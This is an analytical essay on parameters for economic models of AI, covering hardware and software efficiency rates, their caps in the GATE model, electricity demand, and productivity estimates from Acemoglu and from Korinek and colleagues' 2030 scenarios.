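*GATE* limits hardware to 10^23 calculations per dollar per year by default, which is 100,000 times the starting value. Users can set the limit anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25. The default comes from an estimate of how little energy a calculation can use. At best, the present type of silicon chip could perform about 5 × 10^15 calculations per joule with 4-bit numbers. If the price of electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules, enough for about 10^24 calculations. Spreading these over a ten-year life gives 10^23 a year.

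Two steps in this estimate are generous. The starting value counts 16-bit calculations, but the limit counts 4-bit ones, which need about a sixteenth of the energy. Cheaper electricity, which has nothing to do with chip design, adds another factor of ten. With 16-bit numbers and electricity at 10 cents, the same method gives about 10^21, the bottom of *GATE*'s range. That value is therefore plausible for a model that counts only improvements in chips. But the estimate applies only to the present type of chip, and a different technology might exceed it.

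The table shows how long hardware would take to reach two of these limits from 2025 at constant growth, and how far calculation per dollar would rise by 2040.

| Growth per year | Years to 10^23 | Years to 10^21 | Gain by 2040, no limit | Gain by 2040, gradual limit of 10^23 | Gain by 2040, gradual limit of 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5% | 47 | 28 | 38-fold | 23-fold | 17-fold |
| 37% | 37 | 22 | 112-fold | 48-fold | 31-fold |
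| 49% | 29 | 17 | 396-fold | 106-fold | 55-fold |

(If 27.5 percent is a continuous rate, as in *GATE*'s equations, the times in the first row shorten to 42 and 25 years.)

Even at 49 percent a year, hardware would not reach the lowest limit until about 2042. A limit that stops progress abruptly therefore makes no difference to a projection that ends in 2040. *GATE*'s limit is gradual, however, and slows progress from the start. The model multiplies the growth rate that research would otherwise produce by

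(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

where H is hardware efficiency, H_0 its starting value and H_max the limit. The default leaves five tenfold gains to make, and each one removes a fifth of the original growth rate. Hardware approaches the limit but never reaches it.

The last two columns of the table apply this formula and hold the underlying rate constant. At 37 percent, the default limit more than halves the gain by 2040, from 112-fold to 48-fold, even though hardware is then still about 2,000 times below the limit. The modeling assumption about whether progress slows early or continues at the full rate until it reaches the limit can therefore matter more than the difference between 27.5 and 37 percent. There is little sign of early slowing so far, since the gain from the P100 to the GB300 implies the same average rate as the data since 2023.

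*GATE* also limits the total amount of calculation in the world, because computers give off heat. The default limit is 2 × 10^38 calculations a year. The lowest, 8.6 × 10^34, is based on pessimistic assumptions about chips and about as much energy as the world uses today. If calculation grew 2.5-fold a year from *GATE*'s starting value of 10^28 a year, it would reach the lowest limit in about 17 years. Under pessimistic assumptions, both limits would therefore take effect soon after 2040.

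### How cheaper computing can set the pace of growth

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson modeled an economy in which computing gets steadily cheaper at a rate set outside the model. At first, computers take only the jobs that suit them best and make people more productive in the others, so wages rise. Once machines can do most jobs for less than a worker's wage, wages fall along with computer prices, and the economic growth rate rises by an order of magnitude or more.

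A simplified version shows what this depends on. Let output be

Y = K^α N^β Z^(1−α−β)

where K is ordinary capital, N is all work by people and machines together, and Z stands for inputs that nobody can expand, such as land. While people do most of the work, N grows with the population, and cheaper computing adds little. Once machines do nearly all of it, N grows at the rate of spending on machines plus the rate c at which computing improves. If spending on machines and on ordinary capital keeps up with output, which grows at rate g, then

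g = αg + β(g + c), so g = c × β/(1 − α − β)

Growth now depends on the rate of computing improvement, c, and the two are equal when work and fixed inputs have the same weight. With weights of 0.35 for capital, 0.35 for work and 0.3 for fixed inputs, growth is 1.17 times c in log terms. If computing improves by 37 percent a year, output then grows by 44 percent a year. If the weight of fixed inputs is only 0.1 and capital's is unchanged, growth is 5.5 times c, and the same improvement in computing would raise output more than fivefold every year. The scarcity of other inputs can therefore matter far more than the exact hardware rate, though growth that fast is hard to take literally. With no fixed inputs at all, growth keeps accelerating.

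For this to hold, machines must be able to replace people in essentially all work at a low enough cost. If some necessary tasks still require people, their labour acts like land in this equation. Growth also stops if hardware reaches a physical limit and nothing else improves, because c is then zero.

The hardware rate has a clearer effect on when machines become competitive with workers. Suppose a machine that can replace a worker costs 100 times the worker's wage today. If wages stay constant and software doesn't improve, the machine's cost falls to the wage after 19 years if computing per dollar grows 27.5 percent a year, 15 years at 37 percent and 12 years at 49 percent.

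### Demand and electricity

Cheaper computing can raise output this much only if customers want the extra computing and the power system can support it. Kim and colleagues study both conditions by adding US AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), a model of energy markets. Electricity use in this sector equals the number of calculations multiplied by the energy per calculation. In the baseline, energy per calculation stays fixed, and AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, or roughly a tenth of US electricity that year.

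Kim and colleagues then vary how strongly demand for AI computing responds to its price and to national income. Varying the price elasticity between −0.2 and −1.2 changes electricity use by no more than 5 percent. Raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 increases electricity use by about 150 percent by mid-century. The elasticities are assumptions based on studies of internet services and similar industries. The income elasticities estimated for those industries are 1.6 to 2.0, so even the baseline of 2.5 is high.

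The weak response to price is better evidence about the likely effect of an electricity tax than about the effect of cheaper chips. Energy per calculation stays fixed in these runs, so the price of AI computing probably changes little, and elasticity has little effect when the price barely changes. If the price instead fell by 27 percent a year for fifteen years, demand would rise 2.6-fold with an elasticity of −0.2 and 289-fold with an elasticity of −1.2.

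In other runs, energy efficiency improves. If it doubles about every 2.3 years until 2035, electricity use falls to a level that Kim and colleagues call implausibly low. If it improves more slowly, by around 11 percent a year, rising income outweighs the gains much sooner.

GCAM takes national income as given, so a growth projection has to add the effect of AI on income. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, US GDP gains 32 percent by 2030. With an income elasticity of 2.5, that gain would double the demand for AI computing (1.32^2.5 = 2.0). At fixed efficiency, AI data centres would then need about 840 terawatt-hours in 2030, which the GCAM baseline reaches only around 2050.

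## Setting the rate of software efficiency gains

Software efficiency accounts for 60 percent of the growth in the timing example, but its rate is much less certain than the hardware rate. A better method of training an AI system doesn't have a price and a rated speed as a chip does, so researchers infer its value from the computation it saves.

### Measuring the saving

Researchers usually measure gains in software efficiency by picking a level of performance, such as a test score, and comparing how much computation an old method and a new one need to reach it. If the old method needs 100 units and the new one needs 20, software efficiency has risen fivefold, which is called a compute-equivalent gain of five.

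Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to the published results of 231 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They estimated that training methods became about 22,000 times as efficient in roughly a decade. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reran part of the history with small language models. They changed one part of the method at a time, such as the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters or the way the model keeps track of word order, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same error in predicting text.

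Most of the changes improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5, and the individual gains multiplied together came to 21.7. But when Gundlach and colleagues made all the changes at once, the gain was 7.9, so the gains overlap. They then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for designs that use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

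### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Much of the missing factor probably comes from methods that save more as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times at a harder one. They extended these trends to 2023 training budgets and attributed a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. A better rule for dividing a budget between a larger model and more training text contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

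The fitted trend starts at 10^16 calculations and is extrapolated to the 2023 budget, which is about a million times larger, so a small error in the slope would change the total a lot. The experiments also leave out training data and everything developers have invented since 2023. The evidence that the gains depend on scale is stronger than the evidence for the exact total, because the gap between the two designs widened within the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues put the whole gain at about 20-fold, or roughly 30 percent a year, for a developer limited to 10^16 calculations.

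If software gains depend on scale, the software rate in the timing example depends on the other two rates. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gain, in log terms, to methods whose benefit grows with scale. Training budgets grew about 4.1-fold a year in the period they studied, but computing in the timing example grows only 1.64-fold a year (1.20 × 1.37). If the scale-dependent part of the software rate slowed in proportion to the growth of computing, the software log rate would drop from 0.74 to 0.32, and the wait would lengthen from 5.6 to 8.5 years. This is an extreme case, since the switch to transformers also brought a large immediate gain. Still, a modeller who tests a slowdown in chip supply should lower the software rate as well.

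The measured rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are twice as efficient as those at every size. A rate measured against a method that nobody uses any more can therefore overstate how fast current systems are improving.

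### Estimates for training and for running

The efficiency of training AI models and the efficiency of running them can improve at different rates. Tadepalli (2026) collects estimates of both in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. For running, he uses an estimate from *The Price of Progress* that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after adjusting for better hardware. This estimate is based on the prices of a small set of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025. He gives it half the weight in a combined rate and splits the rest equally among three training estimates, one of them for image recognition.

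Recent estimates of efficiency gains in training tend to be higher than older ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold growth a year, and suggests that the efficiency of running models may be growing even faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. The last column of the table applies each estimate to the timing example, with spending and hardware growing as before.

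| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Wait for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 4.6 years (2.9 to 6.4) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training at the largest scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | none given | 5.6 years |
| The same, without gains that grow with scale | Training, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | none given | 11.8 years |
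| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | Training, recent | 6.3-fold | none given | 2.9 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Better algorithms generally | none given | 2 to 6 | 3.0 to 5.8 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 | 4.1 years (2.9 to 7.4) |
| Tadepalli, combined | Training and running | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 4.9 years (2.7 to 7.5) |

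The timing example measures the wait for a given quantity of AI labour, so the estimate for running models fits it best, but that estimate has the least data behind it. Tadepalli's combined range is a reasonable choice for a sensitivity test, although the weights are his own judgement. Leaving out the lowest estimate and sharing its weight between the other two training estimates would raise his central figure from 2.5-fold to 2.9-fold.

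### How the software rate moves the dates

*GATE* starts with software efficiency growing 70 percent a year, compared with 110 percent in the timing example. *GATE*'s figure is a continuous rate, like its hardware rate, and compounds to 101 percent over a year, so the two are close. Their log rates are 0.70 and 0.74, which give waits of 5.8 and 5.6 years. *GATE* does not say which study its figure comes from, but it cites work in which the calculation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. This corresponds to log rates of 0.52 to 0.92, and 0.70 is near the middle of that range.

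A modeller who copied *GATE*'s 70 percent into a model with ordinary yearly growth would get a log rate of 0.53 and a wait of 6.7 years. That mistake adds about a year to the wait, more than the difference in waits between the lowest and highest hardware rates in the previous section. In *GATE*, 70 percent is also only the starting rate, which falls as researchers use up the easier improvements unless research spending rises fast enough to compensate.

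The software rate changes the projected dates more than the hardware rate does because it is larger and less certain. Hardware rates from 27.5 to 49 percent a year give waits of 5.2 to 5.9 years, while Tadepalli's range for software gives waits of 2.7 to 7.5 years. The software rate also matters for whether AI research could speed itself up without extra computing. When Tadepalli varied six inputs to test this, the software rate alone had a first-order Sobol index of 0.45, while the other five together accounted for 0.24.

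Software improvements can also take effect sooner than hardware improvements. In *GATE*, better software raises the output of every chip already in use, but better hardware helps only as new chips are bought. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing, loses 30 to wear and buys 50, leaving 120. The total becomes 138.5 if the new chips are 37 percent better, or 164 if software is 37 percent better instead. The difference fades over a long period of steady growth, because old chips become a small part of the stock, but it matters for a projection of only a few years.

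### Counting the same progress twice

Token prices are easy to look up, but they can mislead as evidence for the rate of software efficiency gains. Tadepalli cites falls of 9- to 900-fold a year in the price of AI work of a fixed quality, depending on the test and the score. He attributes about 1.3-fold a year to hardware and about threefold to software, which multiply to about 3.9-fold, less than half the smallest fall he cites.

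Even a ninefold fall in price is therefore 2.3 times the fall that hardware and software explain. Part of the remainder comes from changes in what sellers charge, and part comes from developers spending more on training so that a smaller model can do the same work. According to Tadepalli, cutting running costs tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Users save money, but the developer's higher training costs offset some of the saving.

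The next table shows what happens to a projection in which spending grows 20 percent a year and prices fall ninefold.

| What the modeller multiplies | Growth of AI work per year | Wait for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Spending 1.2 × hardware 1.3 × software 3 | 4.7-fold | 4.5 years |
| Spending 1.2 × price fall 9 | 10.8-fold | 2.9 years |
| Spending 1.2 × price fall 9 × software 3 | 32.4-fold | 2.0 years |

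The last row counts software efficiency gains twice, because the lower price already includes them. This error compounds, so after five years the projected amount of AI work is 3^5 = 243 times that in the row above. The middle row avoids the double counting, but it assumes that sellers can keep cutting prices faster than their costs fall, which cannot last for long.

The combined price that Bontadini and colleagues favour also includes software gains, so a model that uses it should have no separate software rate.

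### Doing a task more cheaply and doing a new task

All these measurements compare two ways of reaching the same performance. They work less well when a new method does something the old one could not do with any practical amount of computation, because there is no meaningful ratio to report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that better algorithms can bring new capabilities as well as savings.

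*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress in two ways. It looks for models that match an earlier model's capability with less training computation than any model before them, and fits a trend if it finds at least three. It also compares the capabilities of models trained at different dates with similar amounts of computation. Both methods measure progress in training, not how many copies of a system a given number of chips can run.

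The term "efficiency" often hides this distinction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines algorithmic efficiency by the amount of training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that such gains produce more capable systems rather than a larger number of systems. Tadepalli uses "efficiency" to mean how much work a unit of computing does on tasks AI can already do, and "capability" to mean the share of tasks AI can do. If AI writes better code at the same cost, he counts that as a gain in efficiency, because it could already write code.

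His model of an AI laboratory shows why the two cannot replace each other. The table uses his formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks. Research output is scaled to equal 1 when the human staff work without AI.

| | AI labour equal to the human staff | AI labour 100 times the human staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 50% of tasks | 2 | 5.5 |
| AI can do 95% of tasks | 2 | 91 |

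Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50 to 95 percent adds nothing to output if there is little AI labour to do them. Multiplying AI labour by 100 adds fairly little if people still have to do half of the tasks. Making both changes raises output to 91.

*GATE* has a single software index, which multiplies computing for both training and running AI systems. If a new technique cut the cost of running systems by 90% but did nothing for training, any rise in the index would be too large for training or too small for running. Reasoning models, which calculate for longer before they answer, are the opposite case. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these models improved capability as much as a tenfold increase in training computing would, but each answer also costs much more. A tenfold rise in *GATE*'s index would capture the improvement in capability but wrongly make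 running cheaper too.

More efficient training widens the range of tasks AI can do, while more efficient running increases the supply of digital workers. In *GATE*, the supply of digital workers for a given task rises in proportion to effective compute, but the range of tasks rises only with its logarithm. If going from the first automated task to the last takes a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute, doubling software efficiency doubles the supply of digital workers but adds only about 6 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. Projecting when AI can first do most work therefore requires a rate for training efficiency, while projecting GDP requires rates for both training and running efficiency. *GATE* acknowledges that its single efficiency index is a simplification and that the index ignores how gains vary with scale.

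### How far software can improve

*GATE* caps software efficiency at a default of 10^4 in its parameter table but 10^5 in its text, with an allowed range of 50 to 10^8. It gives three rough arguments for a cap of this size.

One estimate starts from ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to test image recognition. According to a theoretical result, a model needs at least as many parameters as the number of data points multiplied by the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. *GATE* takes 1,000 data points and 40 dimensions, assumes 400 small patches of data for each image, and calculates that training requires a minimum of about 10^11 calculations. A leading image model used 4 × 10^21, so *GATE* concludes that training computation could be cut by a factor of about 10^10.

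But 1,000 is the number of categories in ImageNet, and the standard training set has about 1.28 million images. Using the number of images, the same method gives a minimum of about 1.6 × 10^17 calculations, and the possible saving shrinks to between four and five orders of magnitude. The corrected figure falls between *GATE*'s two defaults but supports them only weakly, because the theorem limits the number of parameters, not the calculation needed to find good values for those parameters, and a result about photographs may not carry over to language or office work.

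*GATE* also compares AI with the human brain, which performs perhaps 10^24 calculations in the first 30 years of life. An earlier forecast estimated that training human-level AI would take 10^36 calculations, so the brain appears to be 12 orders of magnitude more efficient. This gap depends almost entirely on the forecast, which is a guess. The largest training run at the start of *GATE*'s simulations uses 5 × 10^25 calculations, only 50 times the brain's total. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began.

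The remaining argument is based on a trend. Software efficiency improved by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for a decade, or four in total, and *GATE* considers another four more likely than not. This is the only argument that leads directly to 10^4, but it only forecasts how long progress will continue, without establishing where it must stop. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the past gains also depended on training budgets growing about fourfold a year, and that growth may not continue.

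Together, the arguments make it plausible that large gains remain, but they don't show that the cap is 10^4 rather than 10^3 or 10^7. The cap matters even when software is far below it, because *GATE* slows software progress gradually from the start, as it does hardware progress. The table applies this slowdown to a constant underlying growth rate of 70 percent in continuous time.

| Cap on software efficiency | Gain by 2030 | Gain by 2040 |
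|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10-fold | 38-fold |
| 10^4 | 18-fold | 530-fold |
| 10^5 | 20-fold | 980-fold |
| 10^8 | 24-fold | 3,000-fold |
| None | 33-fold | 36,000-fold |

The discrepancy between *GATE*'s two defaults changes the 2030 result by about a tenth and nearly doubles the gain by 2040. Removing the cap has a far larger effect, and even a cap of 10^8 reduces the gain by 2040 to a twelfth of what it would be without one. A modeller should therefore test the gradual slowdown separately from the cap, for example by letting software improve at the full rate until it reaches the cap.

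## Setting how much work AI does and the gain on each task

Growth in effective compute raises output only if businesses use AI on real work and save something by doing so. For projections of a few years, economists often skip the chain from chips to AI labour and estimate the use and the saving directly. The calculation is short enough to do by hand:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × reach × use × gain per task

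Reach is the share of human work, weighted by wages, that AI can do or help with. Use, which economists also call diffusion, is the fraction of that work for which people actually use AI. The gain is how much cheaper the work becomes when people use AI. The calculation also includes labour's share of income because reach is a share of wages, and wages make up only about 60 percent of income.

Korinek and colleagues measure the gain on each task as a logarithm. A log gain of 0.45 means the same work costs 36 percent less, or equivalently that productivity on it rises by 57 percent. If AI can help with 30 percent of work and people use it for that work 40 percent of the time, AI is involved in 12 percent of all work. Total factor productivity then rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

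### Hulten's theorem

The calculation uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a good or service becomes slightly cheaper to produce, economy-wide productivity rises by the percentage fall in its cost multiplied by its share of spending. If accounting makes up 2 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2 percent. The modeller doesn't need to know who buys accounting or what they combine it with, because in an efficient economy the spending share reflects how much a little more accounting is worth.

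The theorem is exact only for very small changes. Suppose a task accounts for 5 percent of spending and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If the task becomes 10 percent cheaper, the theorem gives a productivity gain of 0.53 percent and the exact answer is 0.51 percent. If it becomes 100 times cheaper, the theorem gives 26 percent and the exact answer is about 10 percent. The task's share of spending shrinks as its price falls, so each further price cut raises productivity less.

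*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to larger changes. The theorem's error for these changes depends on how easily buyers can substitute one product for another, how industries supply each other, and whether production has increasing or decreasing returns to scale. Baqaee and Farhi find that allowing for this error almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. It also takes 20 percentage points off US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014, because slow-growing industries absorbed a rising share of spending.

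The theorem can also fail in an inefficient economy, such as one where monopolies keep prices well above costs. Prices are then a poor guide to what extra output is worth, and moving workers between firms can itself raise or lower productivity.

The approximation is good for AI's effects over a few years if the gains are small. In the example above, it gives 0.032, while Korinek and colleagues' exact solution is 0.029. In their extreme scenario, the approximation gives 0.144 and the exact formula gives about 0.122, so the approximation overstates the gain by nearly a fifth.

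### Acemoglu's low estimate

Acemoglu applies the theorem to the next ten years. He takes about 20 percent of US work to be exposed to AI and assumes businesses will find it profitable to use AI on 23 percent of that. On this 4.6 percent of all work, AI saves 27 percent of labour costs, and labour is a little over half of total costs. Multiplying these three shares gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.66 percent over the decade. If capital then grows in line with output and has a weight of 0.4, GDP rises by 1.1 percent.

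Critics can object to each of the three main inputs. The 20 percent figure comes from researchers' 2023 ratings of which tasks language models could speed up, and holding it fixed for ten years assumes that AI won't become able to help with more tasks. It is also a cautious reading of those ratings, since Korinek and colleagues use 20 percent as the low end of the rated range and 50 percent as a value near the high end.

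The 23 percent figure is the least relevant to the question. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, in which Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied only computer vision, or AI that interprets images. They identified 420 visual tasks, asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would need to be, and compared the cost of building and running such a system with the wages it would save. In one example, a bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, and they spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating those checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a vision system would cost.

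In the main estimate, each firm pays for its own system at the prices of the time. Most firms instead rent a language model that its developer has already built, so they avoid much of the fixed cost. Svanberg and colleagues find that automation would spread faster if costs fell quickly or if suppliers sold one system to many firms. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that 80 percent of the vision tasks were technically feasible to automate, so cost explains most of the gap between 80 and 23 percent.

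A newer study from the same research group, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), gives an even lower figure for single firms. It allows firms to automate part of a task and leave the rest to a worker, and finds that about 11 percent of the pay for visual tasks is worth automating at the level of the firm. The share rises sharply when one system serves the whole economy, so a modeller's choice of this input is largely an assumption about who builds the system.

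The 27 percent saving is an average from early experiments on writing and customer support. It could be too low, because current systems may save more, or too high, because the experiments covered tasks that suited AI well. Acemoglu considers the second problem more serious and lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent to account for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

The next table reruns his calculation with other values. The 50 percent saving is illustrative.

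| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Use 11% instead of 23% | 0.32% |
| Saving 50% instead of 27% | 1.2% |
| Reach 50% instead of 20% | 1.7% |
| Use 80% instead of 23% | 2.3% |
| Reach 50%, use 80% and saving 50% | 10.7% |

No single change brings the estimate anywhere near explosive growth, but the three increases together multiply it by 16. (At that size Hulten's theorem is no longer accurate, so the last figure is only a rough guide.)

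The calculation also leaves out some ways AI could raise productivity. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the four channels Acemoglu lists. His numbers cover AI taking over tasks and AI helping people with them, but not improvements in work that machines already do or entirely new tasks.

### The model of Korinek and colleagues

Korinek and colleagues published their model in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude. The model is built on the same product of reach, use and gain, but also tracks investment, wages and unemployment month by month until 2030.

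The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work, and everyone else. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4 percent of workers, and AI affects only these, so reach cannot exceed 0.624. When someone uses AI on a task, it either helps a worker or does the work outright, in which case the model counts the work as done by capital. Workers who lose their jobs look for new ones, mostly in the other group, and cognitive wages adjust slowly. AI also creates some new tasks for people.

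All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with a reach of 0.14 and use of 0.10. The reach figure comes from records of how people use Claude at work. Each occupation's score is the share of its working time that goes to tasks with significant Claude use, and cases where Claude only assists count half. The average is 0.22 for cognitive occupations and 0.01 for the rest. The use figure starts from a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues lowered this to 0.10 as a rough allowance for firms using AI for only some of their work.

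These starting values are weaker evidence than they look. The 0.14 measures what people already do with one company's product, whereas the values for 2030 come from ratings of what AI could do. Part of the rise in reach between 2026 and 2030 therefore comes from switching measures. If AI could already help with more than 14 percent of work in mid-2026, the starting value for reach is too low.

### Three scenarios for 2030

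The scenarios differ in how far each input rises by the start of 2030. "New tasks" is the number of tasks AI creates for people per task it automates.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Use | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Log gain per task | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Reach × use × gain | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| Automated part of AI use | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
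| Total factor productivity, relative to the no-AI path | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, relative to the no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. AI is involved in 4 percent of work, compared with his 4.6 percent, and the scenario's log gain of 0.30 equals a cost saving of 26 percent, compared with his 27 percent. The main difference is that the modest scenario reaches these levels in under four years instead of ten.

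Reach is 2.5 times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, use is 3 times as high and the log gain is 2.7 times as high, so their product is 20 times as large. Forecasters who disagree only moderately about each input can therefore project very different economies.

The product also explains why most of the extreme scenario's gain comes late. Reach and use follow S-shaped curves, and in the extreme scenario the log gain rises by 0.10 a year. That scenario's product rises from about 0.006 in mid-2026 to 0.045 at the start of 2028, 0.12 at the start of 2029 and 0.24 a year later, so half of the total arrives in the final year. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, use and productivity gains are rising.

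GDP rises by more than total factor productivity because AI also increases the capital stock, which is 13.8 percent above its no-AI path in the substantial scenario. For the same saving, AI raises productivity equally whether it replaces a worker or assists one, but replacing the worker shifts the task to capital and so requires more investment.

A modeller can separate the effects of reach, use and gain from those of the other inputs that differ between the scenarios by using the paper's equations for an economy in which displaced workers find new jobs at once. This calculation leaves out the small effect of research. With every production input at its extreme value, GDP is about 43 percent above the no-AI path. With the automated part of AI use and the number of new tasks returned to their modest values, GDP is about 24 percent above it. Those two inputs, which are not in the short calculation,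 account for almost half of the GDP increase.

The published GDP gain is 32.4 percent rather than 43 percent because displaced workers take time to find other jobs. The gain also depends on how quickly cognitive wages fall. With fully flexible wages, it is 36.6 percent, and cognitive wages end up 42 percent below their no-AI path. With very rigid wages, it is 29.2 percent, and 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. How easily the economy can add capital has a larger effect, moving the GDP gain between 21 and 43 percent in the paper's reruns.

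### What US adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents said which of eight tasks AI would be able to do as well as a professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also estimated how widely people would use AI, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in another occupation. The researchers converted each person's answers into inputs and ran the model on them.

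The median result is a GDP gain of 8.6 percent by 2030, and the middle half of results falls between 3 and 19 percent. Respondents did not forecast GDP, so these figures combine their beliefs about AI with the researchers' beliefs about the economy. The figures cover only the 3,259 of 10,980 respondents who answered all five questions for 2030. Many of the others were randomly assigned to answer about 2027 instead, and some were excluded because they answered "not sure".

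The median answers were 0.44 for reach, 0.40 for use and 0.44 for the log gain. Their product is 0.077, well above the substantial scenario's 0.054. GDP is still almost the same as in that scenario because respondents expected AI to work with people more often. Their median answer for the automated share of AI use was 47 percent.

Reach depended heavily on how the survey question was worded. Based on answers about the eight tasks, the median cognitive worker expected AI to be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. When the same group was asked about their own working hours, the median was 27 percent. Using 27 percent would lower reach from 0.44 to 0.17, below even the modest scenario, and cut the product of the medians from 0.077 to 0.030.

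The answers about time saved are also a doubtful guide to 2030, because the question was about today's AI. About 30 percent of respondents thought AI saved no time even on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent thought it at least halved the time.

### Where computing costs enter

The model has no input for the price of computing, so a modeller has to represent a faster fall in computing costs by changing reach, use or gain. The scenarios already include some fall in costs, since AI could hardly spread so far without one, but the paper does not specify how much. A modeller should therefore change the inputs only if costs depart from the expected trend.

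Cheaper computing can raise the gain per task, and the effect is larger when computing is a larger share of the cost. Suppose a piece of work costs $100 without AI. With AI it needs $60 of labour and $5 of computing, which is a log gain of 0.43. Halving the price of computing raises the gain only to 0.47. If the same work needs $25 of computing, halving the price doubles the gain, from 0.16 to 0.32. Cheaper computing therefore raises the gain most for AI systems that calculate for a long time on each task.

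AI use may also rise, because more tasks become worth handing to AI. In the model by Svanberg and colleagues, this effect is limited because cheaper chips reduce the costs of training and running a vision system but not the costs of engineering and data. Even free computing would probably not change the bakery's decision, since somebody would still have to build and maintain the system.

Recent data on language models also suggest that price is not the main obstacle to AI use for many firms. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, which tracks business spending. The price of a million tokens fell by 41 percent between March and late summer 2026, from about $1.15 to $0.68. Yet the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1 percent. This is weak evidence about use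 in the model's sense, because firms that already paid for AI were using more of it. Some of the price drop may also reflect a move to cheaper models.

Cheaper training also widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and cheaper computing can make higher accuracy affordable. Li and colleagues find that the cost of accuracy rises steeply as a system approaches perfection, so firms often automate most of a task and pay a person to do the rest. The researchers expect this division of work to last in many jobs even as costs fall.

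The next table starts from the substantial scenario and shows how much the inputs matter. The higher values are illustrative, and the last column uses the short calculation.

| Inputs that cheaper computing raises | Reach × use × gain | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.054 | 3.2% |
| Gain to 0.50 | 0.060 | 3.6% |
| Gain to 0.50, use to 0.50 | 0.075 | 4.5% |
| Gain to 0.50, use to 0.50, reach to 0.35 | 0.088 | 5.3% |

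So the same fall in computing costs could add 0.4 or 2.1 percentage points to productivity. A modeller who uses this approach should report which inputs changed and why.

### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues list many omissions from their model, of which robotics is probably the most important for long-run growth. The model confines AI to cognitive work, and in the extreme scenario wages in all other occupations rise by a third as displaced office workers struggle to move into them. Capable robots would raise output further and remove some of those jobs. The model also excludes improvements in work that machines already did before 2024, one of the channels missing from Acemoglu's numbers.

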